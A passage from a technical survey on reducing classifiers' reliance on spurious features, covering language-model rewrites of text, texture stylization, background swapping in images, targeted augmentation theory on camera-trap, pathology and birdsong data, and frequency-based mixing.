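Paraphrasing worked well against word choice but poorly against sentiment, presumably because a faithful paraphrase of an angry post keeps the anger. Summaries helped more with sentiment, but the detector still scored only 40.0%, which is worse than guessing between true and false, so the summaries must have kept much of the sentiment cue. Combining different kinds of rewrites can remove more of the cue. On a dataset about vaccines, another detector, DeBERTa, scored 44.8% with neutral rewrites alone and 69.2% with both neutral rewrites and summaries.

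The last two rows indicate how much accuracy is lost by rewriting when there is little to remove. Llama mostly failed to imitate writers of a given age or gender, and human experts did barely better than chance at identifying which age or gender it had attempted. Rewriting lowered BERT's accuracy here by 1.6 to 3.8 points. Wan and colleagues suggest that it subtly altered whether some texts were true. The loss is small enough to accept if a strong cue is present, but a developer who rewrites everything as a precaution may lose accuracy for no benefit.

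*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) uses known causal structure to decide what to rewrite. One task is predicting diagnoses from clinical notes. Caregivers differ in writing style, and some see more patients with a certain condition, so style can predict the diagnosis at one hospital but mislead a model at another. The method uses a language model to approximate the note that a different caregiver would have written about the same patient, and keeps the diagnosis as the label. In the experiments, this gave higher out-of-distribution accuracy than algorithms that train for invariance without such rewrites. The method depends on knowing that the caregiver's style is not evidence about the patient.

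### How machine edits compare with human ones

Chen and colleagues compared DISCO's edits with those of Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers. Annotators who saw only the new sentence pairs assigned the intended label to 83.1% of the machine edits and 82.6% of the human ones. With 510 machine edits sampled, that difference is well within sampling error. GPT-3 was better than the crowd workers at turning contradictions into entailments (92.4% against 82.3%) and worse at turning entailments into contradictions (78.5% against 86.4%). Chen and colleagues think GPT-3's more varied changes often produced a neutral pair instead of a contradiction, while people ensured a contradiction with simple tricks such as negation.

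Older generators did worse. In a small study for *CREST* (2023), raters found human edits more valid and more natural than those of two automatic systems. Most edits in the more recent UNMASK audit had the right label, but they only had to preserve the original label, and a judge had already approved them. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compares models as judges. It also asked people to label edits from five generators, and they could report that more than one label fit.

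Machine edits tend to be more varied and less minimal than human edits. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, human edits scored 0.79 and machine edits 0.23 on a 0-to-1 measure of how much the examples in a set repeat one another. The machine edits were also further from the original data, scoring 240 compared with 180 on a measure of distance between datasets. CoBA's edits are deliberately not minimal. In one SNLI example, the premise described a woman on a cellphone by the ocean, and the hypothesis said she was talking to her boyfriend about plans. A crowd worker created a contradiction by rewriting the hypothesis to say "he". CoBA changed both sentences, putting a man by the ocean in one and in a new car in the other.

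Machine edits also save human labor, and the pipelines after Polyjuice need no human labels for their training data. But generating the edits still costs money. DISCO sends GPT-3 a separate request for every phrase in a premise, and Chen and colleagues could not afford to test each part of their pipeline on its own.

To measure downstream gain, Chen and colleagues added different edits to 100,000 SNLI pairs and trained RoBERTa on the resulting data. The stress test adds distracting phrases and noise, and MNLI-hard contains pairs that are hard for a model to classify from the hypothesis alone.

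| Edits added | Examples added | HANS | Stress test | MNLI-hard | Human-edited pairs, both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65.8% | 69.5% | 78.0% | 59.1% |
| Tailor | 92,457 | 55.8% | 62.7% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Crowd workers | 8,330 | 65.5% | 71.3% | 79.0% | 63.6% |
| DISCO | 65,418 | 70.1% | 77.0% | 80.5% | 64.1% |

DISCO's edits did best on all four measures, but they outnumbered the human edits about eight to one. The comparison therefore shows that being able to generate more edits is valuable, but not that a single machine edit is worth more than a human one. More edits are not always better, however, even when they are easy to produce. Tailor's edits lowered accuracy on HANS by 10 points, although Ross and colleagues had raised it with a small number of targeted edits. Wu and colleagues likewise found that Polyjuice's edits stopped helping when they made up too large a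 share of the training data.

*CoBA* provides a comparison from 2025, using ordinary test sets.

| Model | IMDb, human edits | IMDb, CoBA | SNLI, human edits | SNLI, CoBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.2% | 95.4% | 88.0% | 90.1% |
| DeBERTaV3 | 93.8% | 94.1% | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| T5 | 95.1% | 95.3% | 89.9% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT | 97.2% | 96.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |

CoBA's edits were ahead with three of the four models, but only BERT gained more than 0.6 points. Shortcuts can still help on ordinary test sets, but not on the crowd workers' revised film reviews, where BERT scored 52.3% without edits and 87.2% with CoBA's. That gain probably overstates the benefit, because Kaushik and colleagues' BERT had scored 82.2% on revised reviews after training on just 1,700 originals. The corresponding gain on SNLI was from 70.2% to 75.8%. *AutoCAD* (2022), an earlier automatic method, reached 75.6%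 in the same test.

How much machine edits help also depends on how well the generator can do the task. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023), the language models reached about 93% accuracy on sentiment, and their edits raised the accuracy of smaller models by about 11 points. On one of the harder tasks, the edits lowered their accuracy by 4 points. In a task that requires naming the relation between two marked words, for example, GPT-3.5 was supposed to make "painters" the origin of "charcoal", but wrote a sentence in which the charcoal came from beech and vine.

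## Randomizing the style and background of images

Rewriting a text can change its label because the same words often carry both the cue and the content. In a photograph, the cue may be in separate pixels, such as the background, or be a separate property, such as an object's surface pattern. Software can then randomize the cue and leave the content mostly intact.

### Repainting the texture

Style transfer redraws one picture in the style of another. A fast method called AdaIN first passes a photograph through a network that produces a stack of feature maps, each recording where a certain visual pattern occurs. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of each map capture much of the style, while the arrangement of high and low values captures the content. AdaIN replaces the photograph's statistics with those of a painting:

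new map = σ_painting · (map − μ_photo) / σ_photo + μ_painting

A second network turns the new maps back into a picture. The large outlines stay in place, but the painting's colors and brushwork replace the fur, feathers or bark.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434. Texture is a poor predictor of the label in the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet. To check this, they trained a network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. Its top five predictions included the right label for 70.0% of ordinary images but only 10.0% of stylized ones. A full ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the stylized images, so they kept enough shape to identify most objects.

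They measured the effect on the network with a cue-conflict test of 1,280 images, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 81% for one trained on Stylized-ImageNet.

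| Training data for ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% |
| Both | 74.6% |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% |

Training only on stylized images lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 16 points, so texture is useful for recognizing them. Training on both stylized and ordinary images lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points and reduced the error score on corrupted images from 76.7 to 69.3. The corruptions included noise, snow and fog, none of which had appeared in training.

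The last row has the highest accuracy, but the final round of ordinary training may have undone much of the change. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports that a network trained only on stylized images went from a shape bias of 81% to a texture bias of 79.7% after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The network can also still use cues that have a clear outline, such as a watermark, because style transfer does not remove them.

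### Does shape bias cause robustness?

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness to shape, since noise and snow distort textures more than outlines. But stylization also makes the training images more varied, which could help by itself. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues separated the two explanations by training on edge maps, which are black-and-white line drawings extracted from the photographs, in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021). Edge maps keep the shape and remove the texture without adding new styles.

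The experiment used 20 ImageNet classes and a small network, ResNet-18. Each network except the baseline trained first on one kind of altered image, then on a mixture of those images and ordinary photographs. All the networks scored about 87% on ordinary test images. The middle columns give the answer counts for 100 cue-conflict images.

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
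|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps produced more shape answers than training on stylized photographs, but accuracy on corrupted images fell below the baseline. Training on the blended images gave the best accuracy, with a fairly weak shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from varied styles applied to images that still resemble photographs, and that shape bias is mostly a byproduct. Styles taken from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

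A further experiment suggests that the ordinary network already had robust features but gave them too little weight. Mummadi and colleagues froze its main filters and used blurred images to adjust only the parameters that rescale its feature maps, which raised accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%. This isn't a practical remedy because it requires knowing the corruption in advance, but the result is similar to the success of retraining only the last layer on Waterbirds.

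These experiments concern corruptions, and texture may matter more under other changes. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for small sets of spatial frequencies, about 5% of an image's spectrum, that were enough for a model to recognize a class. Most of these sets corresponded to textures. Models that relied on them could still be accurate on new test sets that kept the textures, but this reliance hurt accuracy on sketches, cartoons and paintings. Developers therefore have more reason to reduce texture reliance if they expect drawings than if they expect corruptions such as snow on the lens.

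### Measuring reliance one feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticize the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the transferred "texture" includes color and fragments of shape and covers the background as well as the object, so more of the image supports the texture answer than the shape answer. The human participants chose their answers by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them toward shape.

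A network's preference between conflicting features also doesn't measure how much it relies on each one. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time and recorded how much accuracy remained. They shuffled a 3-by-3 grid of patches to disrupt global shape and a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with an edge-preserving smoothing filter and removed color by converting the images to grayscale. Twenty people and 12 models classified the same images. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the unaltered ones.

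| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. However, some of the difference between the columns (27.6% and 79.5%) may come from how much each edit removed. By their measures, the 6-by-6 shuffle removed about 82% of the shape information, while a smoothing filter nearly the same as the one in the table removed only about 48% of the texture. Comparing the rows avoids this problem, and the basic ResNet-50 lost far more than people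 did when texture was reduced. In this respect, the original finding that people and networks differ still holds, although modern training narrows the difference.

Shape bias is also hard to interpret because it is a ratio. Kim, Lee and colleagues note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. A rise in shape bias may therefore mean only that the model has become worse at using texture. People also find it hard to recognize the cues in many of the conflict images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, participants' agreement about texture was 0.29, compared with 0.80 on images that Kim and colleagues made to show one clear cue at a time.

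With the new images, they measured shape and texture use separately in 32 versions of ResNet-50. Accuracy on ordinary images rose with the use of both, which helps explain why earlier comparisons disagreed. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) had found that models with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet, while studies comparing different architectures had found the opposite. Teaching a network to use shape can help, but making it ignore texture may discard a core feature. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, networks for satellite images depended heavily on texture, and those for medical images often depended on color.

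### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

Replacing a background takes several steps. A segmentation program marks the pixels that belong to the object, producing a mask m that equals 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. The editor cuts out the object, fills the hole it leaves so that the scene can serve as a background for something else, and pastes the object onto another scene:

new image = m · photograph + (1 − m) · new background

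Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used such edits to measure how much networks depend on backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and pasted each object onto a background from either its own class or a random one. Both versions contain pasting marks, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of the background's class. A ResNet-50 trained on unedited images of the nine classes scored 89.9% with matching backgrounds and 75.6% with random ones. The gap was only 6.0 points for a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, and Xiao and colleagues could not explain why. For 87.5% of the objects, they found a background that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's.

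They then trained a network on images of objects with random backgrounds. Its accuracy on random backgrounds was 17.3 points higher than that of a network trained on the original images, and 22.3 points higher when every background came from one particular wrong class. Given only a background, it scored 15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. It did worse than the other network on the original images, where backgrounds are informative. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on which background information the network should still use.

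Modern segmentation and image-filling models make it practical to replace backgrounds in large datasets. *ForAug* (Nauen, Moser and colleagues, 2025) used them to prepare all of ImageNet, then gave each object a new background, size and position every time it came up in training. A medium-sized vision transformer's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet rose from 69.5% to 75.5% when the only other augmentation was basic cropping, flipping and color change. With the strongest standard augmentation, the same model and a smaller one gained nothing, while a larger one rose from 79.3% to 82.4%. On test sets with other kinds of images, gains reached 19 points. Some of the improvement probably comes from varying size and position rather than background.

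Randomizing backgrounds helps most when rare groups are missing from the training data. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) had people mark which patches contained the bird in 287 Waterbirds images, then trained a small network to find the bird in the rest. They gave each bird a background from either a waterbird or a landbird photograph, with equal probability. This makes the background independent of the bird without background labels. They trained every method twice, once on the full dataset and once without the 240 images in which the bird and background don't match.

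| Worst-group accuracy | Full training set | Without rare groups |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Retraining the last layer (DFR) | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues' edits | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Automated background swapping | above 92.7% | 92.2% |

Rebalancing failed when there were no rare examples to upweight, while background swapping created them. Waterbirds is a favorable test for background swapping because the dataset was itself made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. But Roder and Schweighofer also report better results than earlier methods on Spawrious, where an image generator made each picture as a whole.

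Large general-purpose models still have this problem. Without training on Waterbirds, CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%. Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, reached only 70.6% even when prompted to ignore the background.

### Randomizing a simulated world

Domain randomization gives each simulated training scene new textures, colors, lighting and camera positions before it is rendered. Suppose a robot learns to find a cup on a simulated table that is always the same gray. It can succeed by looking for anything that isn't gray, but that rule fails on a real wooden table. If the table's color and pattern change in every scene, the rule already fails in training, and the cup's shape becomes the more reliable cue.

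The variants do not have to look realistic. If they differ enough from one another, the network may treat the real world as one more variant, because it differs from the training scenes in ways the network has already learned to ignore. Changing the scene itself also satisfies the condition for a simulated intervention more closely than repainting a finished picture does. The weakness is that the simulator may not cover every variation that matters. If it never produces reflections, for example, a shiny table can still mislead the robot.

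Robots that learn from recorded demonstrations face a related problem. A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. If a laboratory records all its cup demonstrations in a kitchen and all its drawer demonstrations in an office, the policy can infer the task from the room. It can then ignore the instruction and reach for a cup whenever it sees the kitchen.

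Replacing backgrounds can break the link between room and task if the new backgrounds are independent of the task. *RoboEngine* (2025) compares its generated scenes with several alternatives, including photographs from ImageNet, plain textures and scenes generated without regard to physical feasibility. *RoboAug* (2026) generates a complete background from a randomly chosen description, then pastes the robot arm and the objects it handles on top. Their pixels don't change, so the generator can't move a cup away from the gripper's recorded position. The original demonstrations stay in the training set and preserve some of the link between room and task.

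Pasting leaves the viewpoint unchanged. If the camera stood to the left for every cup demonstration and to the right for every drawer demonstration, the angle of the arm would still indicate the task on any background. Removing that cue requires recording or simulating each task from several camera positions. *RoboAug*'s 500 descriptions also cover only wood, stone and composite materials common on tabletops, so they may not prepare a robot for a cluttered sink.

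### Poor masks, visible edges and implausible scenes

A mask that is too large includes some of the old background, and one that is too small leaves out part of the object. Xiao and colleagues removed the images with the worst masks from their test set by hand, which would be impractical for millions of training images. Nauen and colleagues automated the check by making up to three masks per image and using six classifiers to choose the one whose cutout was easiest to recognize and whose leftover background was least predictive of the class.

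Filling the hole left by a removed object can also reintroduce information about the label. Xiao and colleagues filled it by repeating a strip of the surrounding scene, because a neural network might learn to fill a gap in a flower with an insect. Roder and Schweighofer found that scrambled pixels or a constant color worked almost as well as a neural network. For microscope images, *Bg-Mix* (2026) includes an option that avoids the hole by enlarging the biggest square that contains no object.

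Pasted objects often have rough edges. When Xiao and colleagues replaced each object's background with one from the same class, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 89.9%, even though the new background still suited the label. Visible edges and traces of the old scene may account for part of that drop. Nauen and colleagues blur the boundary slightly, as does *Bg-Mix*.

Random pasting also produces scenes that would never occur. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models on objects placed on backgrounds that ranged from closely related to unrelated. Accuracy fell steadily as the backgrounds became less related, by 9 to 19 points in all. In some of the images that one vision transformer got wrong, many parts of the image still pointed to the right object, so the failure lay partly in how the model combined the evidence. Bersch and colleagues did not train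 models on such scenes, which leaves open whether training would correct this. Nauen and colleagues' method can also restrict each object to backgrounds from its own class. This makes the scenes more plausible, but the background still predicts the label.

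## Choosing which features to randomize and which to keep

Whether to randomize part of a background depends on whether that part is related to the label. Ecologists monitor wildlife with stationary cameras called camera traps, so all the pictures from one camera share nearly the same scenery. A fallen tree in view has nothing to do with which species walk past it. The surrounding savanna helps identify the species, because a wild African elephant might live there but not in a Guatemalan forest. This information is often needed, since many of the animals are blurred, distant or half hidden. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, looked for edits that randomize features like the tree and keep features like the savanna.

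### Four kinds of feature

Each camera is a domain. In other tasks, the domain might be a hospital or a microphone. Gao and colleagues sort features by whether they depend on the label and whether they depend on the domain.

| Feature | Depends on the label? | Depends on the domain? | Example from camera traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Yes | No | The animal's appearance |
| Useful domain feature | Yes | Yes | The habitat |
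| Spurious domain feature | No | Yes | A fallen tree |
| Noise | No | No | The direction the animal faces |

Object features and useful domain features are both core features, because they help predict the label at any camera. The second column describes all the cameras where the model might be used, not just those in the training set. Across all possible cameras, fallen trees are unrelated to species. But if the only training camera with a fallen tree in view recorded mostly warthogs, the tree predicts warthogs in the training data.

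Generic augmentation, such as flipping a picture left to right, changes only noise. Domain-invariant augmentation tries to randomize everything that differs between domains, including useful features such as habitat, for example by pasting an animal onto a background from any camera. Targeted augmentation randomizes the spurious domain features and keeps the useful ones, for example by pasting the animal only onto backgrounds from suitable habitats.

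### Why the number of domains matters

Gao and colleagues compare the three kinds of augmentation in a linear regression model. Each domain has p_robust useful attributes and p_spu spurious ones, p_dom in total, all drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance τ². A model never sees these attributes directly. It sees features that equal the attributes plus noise of variance σ², and the ratio γ² = τ²/σ² measures how much domains differ compared with examples from the same domain. The outcome is

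y = β_obj · x_obj + β_robust · μ_robust + random error

where x_obj stands for the object features, μ_robust for the domain's useful attributes, and the β's for the strength of their effects. The training data come from D domains, with unlimited examples from each.

Each domain has only one combination of useful and spurious attributes. With few domains, a model can memorize which attributes occurred together and infer the useful ones from the spurious ones. More images from the same domains, such as the same cameras, won't fix this because they repeat the same combinations.

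The results concern excess error, which is the expected squared error on new domains minus that of the best possible linear model. All three contain the same constant:

C = τ² · γ² · ‖β_robust‖² / (1 + γ²)

Here ‖β_robust‖² is the squared length of β_robust, so C grows with the influence of the useful attributes.

With no augmentation, and D smaller than p_dom, the excess error is at least

C · (1 − D/p_dom)

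The D training domains vary in at most D independent directions, so the model learns nothing about the other directions. On average, those unseen directions contain a fraction 1 − D/p_dom of the useful signal. Generic augmentation has the same lower bound, since a model with unlimited examples has already learned to ignore noise.

With domain-invariant augmentation, the excess error is exactly C regardless of the number of domains. The model loses the useful domain features along with the spurious ones, and adding domains can't restore them.

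With targeted augmentation, the excess error is at most

C · [1/D + 2(p_robust + 2) · log(4 · D · p_robust) / (D · (1 + γ²r)²)]

This bound requires γ² > 1 and holds for any r between 0 and 1 that satisfies D > 2(p_robust + 2) · log(4 · D · p_robust) / (1 − r)². As the number of domains D grows, the bound shrinks as O(log D / D). It depends on the number of useful attributes but not on the number of spurious ones, because the edits have removed the spurious attributes from consideration.

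Suppose there are 5 useful and 500 spurious attributes, and γ² is 10, as in Gao and colleagues' simulations. The table gives excess error as a percentage of C.

| Training domains | None or generic, at least | Domain-invariant | Targeted, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 100% | No guarantee |
| 200 | 60% | 100% | 6% |
| 400 | 21% | 100% | 1% |

With 50 domains, a model trained without augmentation can do little better than one that ignores domain features. The guarantee for targeted augmentation starts at about 108 domains, but only because the bound is loose. The average error with 50 domains is well below 1% of C when calculated from the exact expression in the proof.

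The simulations drop the assumption of unlimited data. With 100,000 examples in total, the results matched the theory. With 5,000, however, generic augmentation reduced the error because it stopped the model from memorizing examples by their noise. Domain-invariant augmentation also did better than no augmentation when there were few domains, but did worse as the number of domains grew.

The theory assumes that the new domains come from the same distribution as the training domains, and it measures average error across them. It doesn't protect against changes in the useful features themselves. For example, if an invasive species spread to a new habitat, a model that relied on habitat would be more likely to miss it.

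### Cameras, hospitals and microphones

Gao and colleagues tested targeted edits on three real datasets. In iWildCam, the task is to identify the species in a camera-trap picture. The dataset has 182 classes and 243 training cameras. Their program cuts out the animal and pastes it only onto empty pictures from cameras that also photographed that species in the training data. About 48,000 of the 129,809 training images are empty, which provides plenty of backgrounds.

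In Camelyon17, the model decides whether a piece of a tissue slide contains a tumor. Hospitals stain their slides in slightly different colors, and in the three training hospitals the color happens to predict the label. Hospitals also differ in how advanced their patients' cancers are, which affects how the cells look and is useful for diagnosis. Stain color jitter converts each pixel's color into amounts of dye, randomly scales and shifts those amounts, and converts them back into a color. The shapes of the cells stay the same.

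BirdCalls contains 4,897 five-second recordings from 12 microphones in the Amazon, Hawaii and the northeastern United States. Gao and colleagues turned the recordings into images of pitch over time, cut out the bird calls and pasted them onto recordings without birds from the same region. This keeps regional sounds such as insect calls, which indicate what birds live in the region. The researchers also varied the colors of these images to imitate differences in microphone settings.

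The table shows results for cameras, hospitals and microphones absent from training. The metric is accuracy for Camelyon17 and macro F1 for the other two datasets. Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each species, then averages those scores so that rare species count as much as common ones. LISA is a domain-invariant method that blends examples of the same class from different domains.

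| | No augmentation | LISA | Best baseline | Targeted edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 30.2 | 29.6 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 65.2 | 73.6 | 75.3 | 90.5 |
| BirdCalls | 27.8 | 29.4 | 31.8 | 37.8 |

On each dataset, the best baseline was a generic augmentation. For the two image datasets it was random combinations of standard image distortions, and for the recordings it was random filtering of high or low pitches. Other generic methods lowered the score. CutMix, for example, reduced it to 28.4 on iWildCam and to 60.9 on Camelyon17, in the latter case perhaps because combining patches from two tissue samples jumbles the cells.

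### How much the selection adds

To find out whether keeping the habitat mattered, Gao and colleagues repeated the pasting without any restriction on the backgrounds.

| Macro F1 | No augmentation | Any background | Matching background |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 30.2 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| BirdCalls | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

Restricting the backgrounds added 1.8 points on iWildCam and 4.1 on BirdCalls. Pasting onto all backgrounds still beat the best baseline, and it beat no augmentation by a wide margin, accounting for more than half of the total gain on each dataset. This result conflicts with the theorem for unlimited data, where discarding every domain feature is the worst option in the table above, but it fits the simulations with few examples and few domains. A designer who can't tell which parts of the background are useful may therefore do better by randomizing all of it than by leaving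 it alone.

The selection also took less expertise than it might seem, because matching animals to cameras that saw the same species requires only the labels and a record of which camera took each picture. When Gao and colleagues instead used the cameras' approximate coordinates to paste animals within the same country, the score was 36.7, practically the same as the 36.5 from matching by species. But if only one camera saw a species, the species rule pastes every copy onto that camera's own backgrounds, so features such as a fallen tree stay in the picture.

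### Targeted edits after pretraining

The gains were smaller for CLIP, which was pretrained on a much broader set of images and captions. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it, the targeted edits raised its score from 43.5 to 45.5 on iWildCam and from 96.0% to 97.1% on Camelyon17. The second gain cut the error rate by more than a quarter, from 4.0% to 2.9%.

Pretraining can sometimes replace a targeted edit. *Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) tested each alone and both together. The pretraining used generic augmentation and no labels. In AstroClassification, one of the datasets, the task is to identify the kind of object that produced a changing pattern of light in the sky.

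| New domains | Neither | Pretraining only | Targeted edit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 30.4 | 31.2 | 36.1 | 36.9 |
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 65.2% | 91.4% | 90.5% | 94.9% |
| AstroClassification (accuracy) | 61.3% | 67.8% | 67.5% | 79.9% |

Pretraining alone did as well as the stain edit on the tissue slides but barely helped on the camera traps. Qu and Xie explain that pretraining carries over to new domains only if its generic edits make pictures look more like those that share their class or domain than like those that share neither. They estimated this similarity by how often a classifier confused two groups of edited pictures. The condition held for the slides but narrowly failed for the camera traps, where the classifier confused groups that differed in both species and camera 7.6% of the time, and groups that differed only in species 7.1% of the time.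 That gap is small, and the pretraining data could also explain the results, because the network for the slides had pretrained on slides, while the one for camera traps had pretrained on ImageNet's general photographs.

For the astronomical data, the designers knew precisely what to change. Experts can label only bright, nearby objects, but most of what a telescope records is faint and far away. Qu and Xie simulated moving each labeled object farther away by stretching its light in time and wavelength and adjusting its brightness. On its own, this lowered accuracy on nearby objects from 71.6% to 68.8%, a reasonable loss if the goal is accuracy on distant ones.

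They generalize the procedure. The designer picks a feature that differs between the training data and the new setting, estimates its distribution in the new setting, and writes a program that can set the feature to any chosen value in an example. The program then draws new values from that distribution. Estimating the distribution requires unlabeled data from the new setting, which Gao and colleagues did not use.

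### When the designer does not know what is spurious

Gao and colleagues' edits depended on knowledge of habitats, dyes and regional birdsong. But people often lack such knowledge, and what they learned from one dataset can mislead them on the next.

A feature can be worth keeping even when a model relies on it too much, as with color in infrared images of tissue. In *Anatomy of a failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) imaged the same prostate tissue twice, once with ordinary stains and once in infrared. The infrared "colors" measure how strongly proteins, fats and other molecules absorb light, so they carry direct evidence about disease. Randomizing them as freely as one might randomize stain colors would destroy a core feature. Yet the infrared model relied on them too much. They accounted for 79% of its measured sensitivity to color, shape and texture, and reducing every image to a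 single overall spectrum changed its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Its accuracy on new patients was 76.4%, compared with 83.9% for the model trained on stained tissue. A designer would want to weaken the model's dependence on color without making color useless, but can't tell how far to go just from knowing that color is a core feature.

### Learning what to randomize

Gao and colleagues suggest that future methods might infer the useful features from the training domains, but their theory describes settings with too few domains. If 50 cameras are too few for a model to separate the habitat from the fallen trees, they may also be too few for an algorithm to decide which of the two to randomize. The algorithm would then need extra information. The selection procedure of Ilse and colleagues doesn't provide it, because it favors augmentations that hide the domain, and both habitat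 and fallen trees help to identify a camera.

More recent methods take the extra information from unlabeled pictures of the new domains. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, use the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine detail. Each wave has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phase preserves much of an image's structure, so the method keeps the phase of a labeled training picture and mixes its amplitudes with those of another picture:

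new amplitude = (1 − λ) · training amplitude + λ · other amplitude

The number λ sets the mixing strength. Because the result can look blurred, the method also blends the two pictures pixel by pixel and combines both versions. The method rests on the assumption that amplitudes carry mostly the features that should vary, so nobody has to specify that stain color or background is spurious.

*D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up by some of the same researchers. It calculates how much the model's training loss would change if the amplitude of each wave changed slightly, then mixes most strongly where the loss is most sensitive. The table compares both methods with Qu and Xie's combination of pretraining and hand-designed edits.

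| New domains | Pretraining only | With hand-designed edit | With frequency and pixel mixing | With D-GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 31.2 | 36.9 | 36.3 | 36.8 |
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 91.4% | 94.9% | 96.3% | 96.4% |

The automatic methods did better on the slides, where the main nuisance is an overall difference in color, which mixing amplitudes can easily imitate. On the camera traps, where part of the background is worth keeping, they only matched a rule based on species records. On BirdCalls, they scored 38.3 and 40.7, compared with 37.8 for Gao and colleagues' edit, which did not benefit from the same training procedure.

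These methods still leave choices to the designer. Wang and colleagues found that performance on new domains varied noticeably with the mixing ratios, and they acknowledge that the ratios need tuning. A bad choice can greatly reduce accuracy, as when blending pixels alone cut it from 91.4% to 69.8% on Camelyon17. D-GAP sets the strength of the amplitude mixing automatically. It beat the best fixed mixing pattern by 0.3 points on Camelyon17, 0.8 on iWildCam and 2.3 on BirdCalls, but each training step took 90 milliseconds, compared with 24 for standard training.

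Sensitivity is also an uncertain guide to which features are spurious, as the D-GAP researchers point out. A good model should be sensitive to core features, so D-GAP would mix those strongly too. In a dataset of galaxies photographed by two telescopes, they found that the 10% of waves to which the model was most sensitive overlapped slightly more between different classes from the same telescope (0.555 on a scale from 0 to 1) than between the same class from different telescopes (0.545). Sensitivity therefore reflects the domain to some extent, but the difference is too small to separate spurious features from core ones.

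Labeled examples from the new setting give more direct evidence. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) recommends tuning the augmentation, like any other hyperparameter, on a small labeled sample of test data. If no such sample exists, a developer can set aside a few of the training domains instead. Gao and colleagues tuned their iWildCam models this way, including how often to apply the pasting, using cameras that appeared in neither the training set nor the final test.

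## Generated images for rare groups

Image generators can make changes that pasting an object onto a new background cannot, such as turning an X-ray of a sick woman into one of a healthy woman. One way to use them against spurious correlations is to sample new members of a rare group, for example by prompting a text-to-image model for a photo of a waterbird in a forest. This works even if the dataset contains no such picture, but everything in the new image comes from the generator, including the look of the bird and the style of the photo. The other way is to change one attribute of a real image. Edited images stay closer to the real data, but editing only a few originals gives limited variety.

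### From fixed parts to editing by description

*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (Sauer and Geiger, 2021) splits image generation among three networks, one each for the object's shape, its texture and the background. The system then uses the shape as a mask to paste the texture onto the background. Each network receives its own class label, so the system can combine the shape of one class with the texture of a second and the background of a third. Texture and background don't help a classifier learn to identify the shape in such images. But the three parts are fixed in advance, so the method is poorly suited to an attribute such as a person's sex, which affects both shape and texture.

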